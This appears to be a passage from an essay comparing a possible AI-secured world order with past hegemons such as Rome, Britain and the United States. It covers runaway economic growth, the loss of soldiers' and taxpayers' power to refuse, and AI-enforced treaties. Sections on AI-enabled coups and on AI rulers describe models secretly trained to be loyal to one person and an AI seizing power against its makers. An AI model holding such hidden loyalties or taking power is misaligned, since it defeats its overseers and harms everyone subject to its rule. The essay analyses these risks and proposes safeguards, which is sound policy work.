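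This reply is strongest in the first years. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The leader would then have to monitor ordinary computers in every country, which is much closer to an empire's control than to a hegemon's.

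## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

Every dominant power so far has needed people and countries it did not fully control. A country with a decisive lead in AI might eventually need neither. That would affect how long its order lasted, how it treated people, and whether "hegemon" still described it.

### Could a lead become permanent?

Britain produced about 9% of the world's output in 1870, near the height of its power, according to Wikipedia's *List of countries by largest historical GDP*. The American share was about 29% in 1960, its highest figure in the list. The rest of the world combined always produced much more than the leader, and some of it eventually caught up. In January 2026 the White House, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, asked whether AI might separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did, and said the administration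 was preparing for "American AI dominance".

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the AI research group Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that the leading country's share of world output could pass 99% without that country attacking anyone. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. But once machines can do both mental and physical work, a country can use its output to build more of these machines, which produce more output, so growth speeds up.

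Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so a country that is 50% larger also grows 50% faster. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a country needs 14 years to become 50% larger, so a follower whose rival is 50% larger is 14 years behind. If the follower takes the same path as the leader, it stays 14 years behind. Once output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large as the follower and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

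The equation cannot hold forever, because it predicts infinite output at a definite date. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

Trade makes the leader's task harder. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other countries traded freely with one another, they would together be the larger economy and would outgrow it. The leader therefore first needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the total.

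The eightfold figure seems high. Wikipedia's estimates put Britain at 1.8% of world output in 1600 and 9.1% in 1870, a fivefold rise over 270 years. A fivefold rise would still give the United States about 63%, but only if the rise came before other countries had similar AI.

The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, so they could try to outgrow the rest of the world together. But Davidson points out that if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology could hold such a coalition together, but after the tariffs of 2025, allies would probably want more assurance.

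Copying is probably the biggest obstacle. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. American AI companies would also want to sell abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might show Germans how to build robots in a German factory, and those robots could then build more robots there. The US government could ban such sales, but this would make Americans poorer at first. Davidson expects a ban only if a small group had seized power or if the United States and its allies were trying to outgrow authoritarian states, as they have begun to do with chip controls.

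Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied in a LessWrong discussion of the essay that people copy at human speed. If AI let the leader progress at 100 times the normal rate, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of normal progress, and anything a rival copied would already be obsolete. Davidson answered that rivals would have AI to help them copy, and that firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, could refuse the leader's terms and deal with the runner-up six months later. Both agreed that the United States could outgrow everyone if its AI were that far ahead. They disagreed mainly about how quickly robots could build more robots.

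Davidson deliberately leaves out military attack, which is a large omission when rivals may prefer to strike early. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a 2026 post about whether one company or country could come to dominate AI, describes a race in which the leader has to become too strong to stop before its rivals recognize the danger and unite. Napoleon and Hitler both advanced quickly but then slowed, which gave their enemies time to form coalitions. By this reasoning, a change that takes ten years is much less likely to produce a single winner than one that takes a few months. Qin is a counterexample, since its rise took more than a century and its rivals still did not unite for long.

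*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, uses a model to study when a temporary lead becomes lasting. One bloc gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, and the model tracks the gaps between the two blocs in AI quality, adoption and amount of hardware. Better AI is used more widely, which generates data that improves the AI and income that pays for more chips. Copying and wear reduce the gaps.

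In the simplest case, chips are plentiful and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. The leader is ahead in quality and in use, and each gap feeds the other. The lead grows if the product of the two feedback strengths is greater than the product of the rates at which the gaps would otherwise close. Suppose each gap would close at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the product of the rates is 0.04. If each feedback strength is 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If each is 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows.

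Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which would give it 99% of their combined income. This gap often appeared even when the head start was short. Depending on how quickly capital could move, it appeared in 39 or 46% of runs with a three-month head start and in 58 or 62% of runs with a two-year one.

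These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. For each run, Sytsma drew a number between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely. A positive number meant that AI accelerated its own improvement, which is called an "intelligence explosion", so about five runs in eight had one built in. Those runs account for 96% of the 100-fold gaps. By a rough calculation, such a gap appeared in nearly 80% of the runs with an intelligence explosion and about 5% of the others. The model also leaves out war, alliances and the possibility of losing control of the AI.

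Sytsma also tested whether the follower could recover by restricting the leader's chips, investment and research once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but only about 12% of the runs with one.

The American lead over China falls within the range that Sytsma tested. In its 2026 paper *2028*, Anthropic put the lead at several months or more and thought that tighter controls might extend it to one to two years. In Sytsma's model, a lead of a few months could be enough if AI is rapidly improving itself; otherwise, even two years probably would not be enough.

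A country that was far enough ahead could also claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and Davidson argues that if the leader took most of the rest, it would stay ahead even after other countries had learned everything it knew. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives examples on Earth, such as buying up rare minerals and the best sites for power stations before others see their value.

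If the lead did become permanent, an AI-secured order would look worse than its predecessors. A good order would last longer too, but the leader would have less reason to make it good. In Ikenberry's account, victorious states accept limits on their power to protect their interests after they decline, and a country that expected to stay on top forever would not need that protection. People also could not outlast a bad regime, as Qin's subjects did within 15 years. Olson's "stationary bandit" gives some reason for hope, because a ruler who expects to stay benefits from having productive subjects, but only if the ruler needs what they produce.

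### Soldiers and taxpayers who could refuse

Roman emperors relied on local landowners to collect taxes and on legions that could overthrow an emperor. British governments needed votes and loans. In 1946 protests by American soldiers made it harder for Washington to keep a large army abroad, and in 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains how a government's dependence on its own people limits its power over them. A government cannot mistreat its soldiers and police too badly, or the part of the population they come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. As a last resort, people can revolt. Automated weapons would remove the need for willing soldiers, and AI surveillance could identify the organizers of a revolt before it began.

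Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each has a 95% chance of obeying, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all 100 obey is 0.6%. If AI reduced the number needed to five, the chance would be 77%. Real officers watch one another and tend to change sides together, so the difference would be smaller in practice. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

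In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to him or her, and those models might pass this loyalty on to models they helped build. Or a few executives or officials could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term "snap coups" because whoever controlled a superintelligence might take over before anyone could react.

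Outsiders might not know that such a system existed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that governments know little about the systems that AI companies use internally. It adds that the plotters could include people who had stolen access, or the AI itself.

Soldiers' ability to refuse orders has sometimes done harm. Roman soldiers who could choose their emperor started civil wars, and an automated army that obeyed only a lawful successor would have saved many lives. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly want AI to refuse to help with coups. They also want audits to find hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the best systems. These measures could protect people better than human soldiers ever have, but those who control the AI would have to accept them while they still had the power to reject them.

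The economist Carvalho (2025) makes a related argument in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. Industrial countries built welfare states partly because they feared revolution, and governments paid for schools and hospitals partly because they needed educated, healthy workers. If machines did the work and the fighting, elites would have less reason to keep any of this. Carvalho thinks this outcome is unlikely but possible, and compares it to what colonialism did to indigenous societies. The comparison seems apt because settlers who wanted land but didn't need its inhabitants' labor were often the most destructive.

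The loss of these checks would affect foreigners too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes that countries insist that their adversaries keep humans in control of weapons, because humans can disobey. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. But a country trying to dominate the world would have little interest in agreeing to keep humans in control, because soldiers who can refuse to start a nuclear war could also refuse to fight for conquest.

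*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself prove that people would lose control permanently, and that anyone who predicts this must also explain why courts, elections and other ways of correcting mistakes would fail. That is reasonable, but these institutions have always depended on people who would enforce a court's ruling against the government. If machines did the enforcing, whether these institutions still worked would depend on whose orders the machines followed.

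The loss of human checks is the strongest reason to expect an AI-secured order to be worse than its predecessors. Britain's record in India shows how a government can treat people who have no say in its decisions, and even Britain needed Indian soldiers and taxpayers. A leading state with AI would still depend on foreign chip factories and human technicians for at least some years.

### A government instead of a hegemon

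Hegemonic stability theory, balance-of-power theory and power transition theory all assume independent states under anarchy. Full control by one actor would be a hierarchy, which Monteiro explicitly excluded from his theory. These theories may still apply while the leader is pulling ahead, because other states could still refuse its demands. After that, Rome would be a better guide than Britain or the United States. The relevant questions would be those we ask about governments, such as who chooses the ruler, what happens when the ruler dies, and how subjects can complain.

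Hierarchy would probably be better for peace between states, since disarmed states cannot fight wars. But Rome's most destructive internal wars were often fought over the throne, and a world government would give its ruler even more power than Rome's emperors had. AI might make such wars rarer by making rebellion hopeless, but this would also protect cruel rulers.

The ruler might also be a company rather than a state. Davidson works out what a company would need to outgrow the world. If it had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital, it would have to double that capital every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion. The world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. Davidson bet against this because he first expected a doubling to take about a year, but he later thought faster doubling was more plausible. The company would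 also have to keep its own government from intervening.

The East India Company is a precedent for rule by a company. It won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 and kept collecting them through a famine in 1769 and 1770 that killed perhaps several million people. Its shareholders wanted dividends and had never met the people who were starving. Parliament gradually brought the company under control and took over its territories in 1858. If a company used AI to outgrow the rest of the world, no government would have the power to do the same to it.

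The ruler might be the AI itself. One reader of the post about escape velocity doubted that the winner of a very fast transition would be human. Another noted that copies of the same AI could probably cooperate better than people, which would remove a problem that has always limited the size of organizations. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* added that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. Something like this happened in Egypt in 1250, when the Mamluks, whom the sultans had bought as slaves and trained as soldiers, killed their sultan and took his place.

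The Mamluks still needed food, taxes and a working society. Nobody knows what an AI ruler would want, so we can learn very little from past eras about how it would behave. The prospects of an AI-secured order are therefore more uncertain. They are probably also worse, because an AI that seized power against its makers' wishes would have shown that it did not share their aims.

### Cheap generosity and enforceable promises

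Some differences favor an AI-secured order. The Marshall Plan cost about 1% of American national income a year. The same share today would be about $300 billion. If AI made the American economy 100 times as large, it would be about $30 trillion, or roughly $3,700 a year for every person in the world. A leader could end poverty everywhere with that small share of its income. The leader would also have less to gain from tribute or forced labor, which were among the main reasons for past conquests.

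But a government that can afford to be generous may still choose not to be. Britain paid to feed Bihar in 1874 but let people starve in southern India three years later, when it was not noticeably poorer. Some things would also remain scarce, including land, energy at any given time, and the status of being in charge. Abundance makes an AI-secured order look better mainly if some of the people in control care about everyone else, though they would not have to care very much.

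AI might also help states keep promises to one another. Suppose two countries are disputing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever won. The stronger country would win 70% of the time, so it expects 60 from a war and its rival expects 20. Both would prefer a deal that gave the stronger country 70 and the weaker one 30.

Now suppose that in ten years the stronger country would win a war 95% of the time. It will then expect 85 from a war, so it will demand at least that much, leaving its rival at most 15. The rival can foresee this, and would do better to fight now for an expected 20. If something could hold both countries to the original deal, neither would want to fight.

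An AI that two countries had both built and inspected might be able to enforce an agreement between them. It could control certain weapons and use them only against whichever side broke the agreement. It could also avoid the Baruch Plan's problem of inspectors learning which sites to bomb, because it could examine everything, report only whether it had found a violation, and then delete what it had seen. Davidson suggests that members of a coalition might use AI in a similar way to promise never to split.

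The main difficulty is that each country would worry that the other had secretly made the AI enforcer loyal to itself, a problem that also worries people who study coups. The AI would only need to be safer than the alternative, and a country that expected to lose everything within a year might accept quite a large risk. However, an agreement that nobody can break could also be a bad one. Under the Concert of Europe, some monarchs guaranteed one another's rule over their own people. Leaders with AI enforcers could do the same, and no revolution would end the arrangement.

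Enforceable promises would make dominance safer if the leader bound itself before it won, because nobody could force it to do so afterwards. Such promises would also weaken the case for seeking dominance at all, because if AI can make a treaty between rivals reliable, the rivals can stop dangerous AI projects together. Aschenbrenner rejects such a treaty because a rival that cheated could win everything, but an enforcer that caught cheats quickly would make cheating much less tempting.

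### How much should past eras count?

These differences make history weaker evidence, though still useful. Suppose someone starts out thinking that an AI-secured order is equally likely to be benign or abusive. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the record of past dominance favors a benign order by 3 to 1, because the probability of seeing such a record is 0.6 if the AI order will be benign and 0.2 if it will be abusive. The probability of a benign order then rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

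Now suppose there is only a 30% chance that the past is relevant to AI. If it isn't, we would be equally likely to see this record whichever way the AI order turned out, so both probabilities are 0.4. Averaging over the two possibilities gives:

- If the order will be benign: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46
- If it will be abusive: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.34

The probability of a benign order is now 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.34), or 57.5%. Most of the effect of the evidence has gone.

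The same discount applies to evidence that past dominant powers were abusive. If the record favored an abusive order by 3 to 1, the probability of a benign one would fall only to 42.5%. Critics who cite Britain's famines or Rome's massacres therefore have to show that the causes of those harms would still operate under AI, just as admirers of the Pax Romana have to show that the causes of its peace would.

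Direct arguments about AI can easily matter more than the discounted historical record. If someone who has reached a 57.5% probability of a benign order then decides that the loss of human checks halves the odds, the probability falls to about 40%. That is a bigger change than the historical evidence produced.

How much to discount the historical evidence also depends on the period. In the first years of a lead, rivals would still have nuclear weapons, and the leader would still need soldiers, allies and foreign factories. If the past had an 80% chance of being relevant to those years, the same 3-to-1 evidence would raise the probability from 50% to 70%. If one actor controlled nearly everything and needed nobody, even a 30% chance of relevance might be too high.
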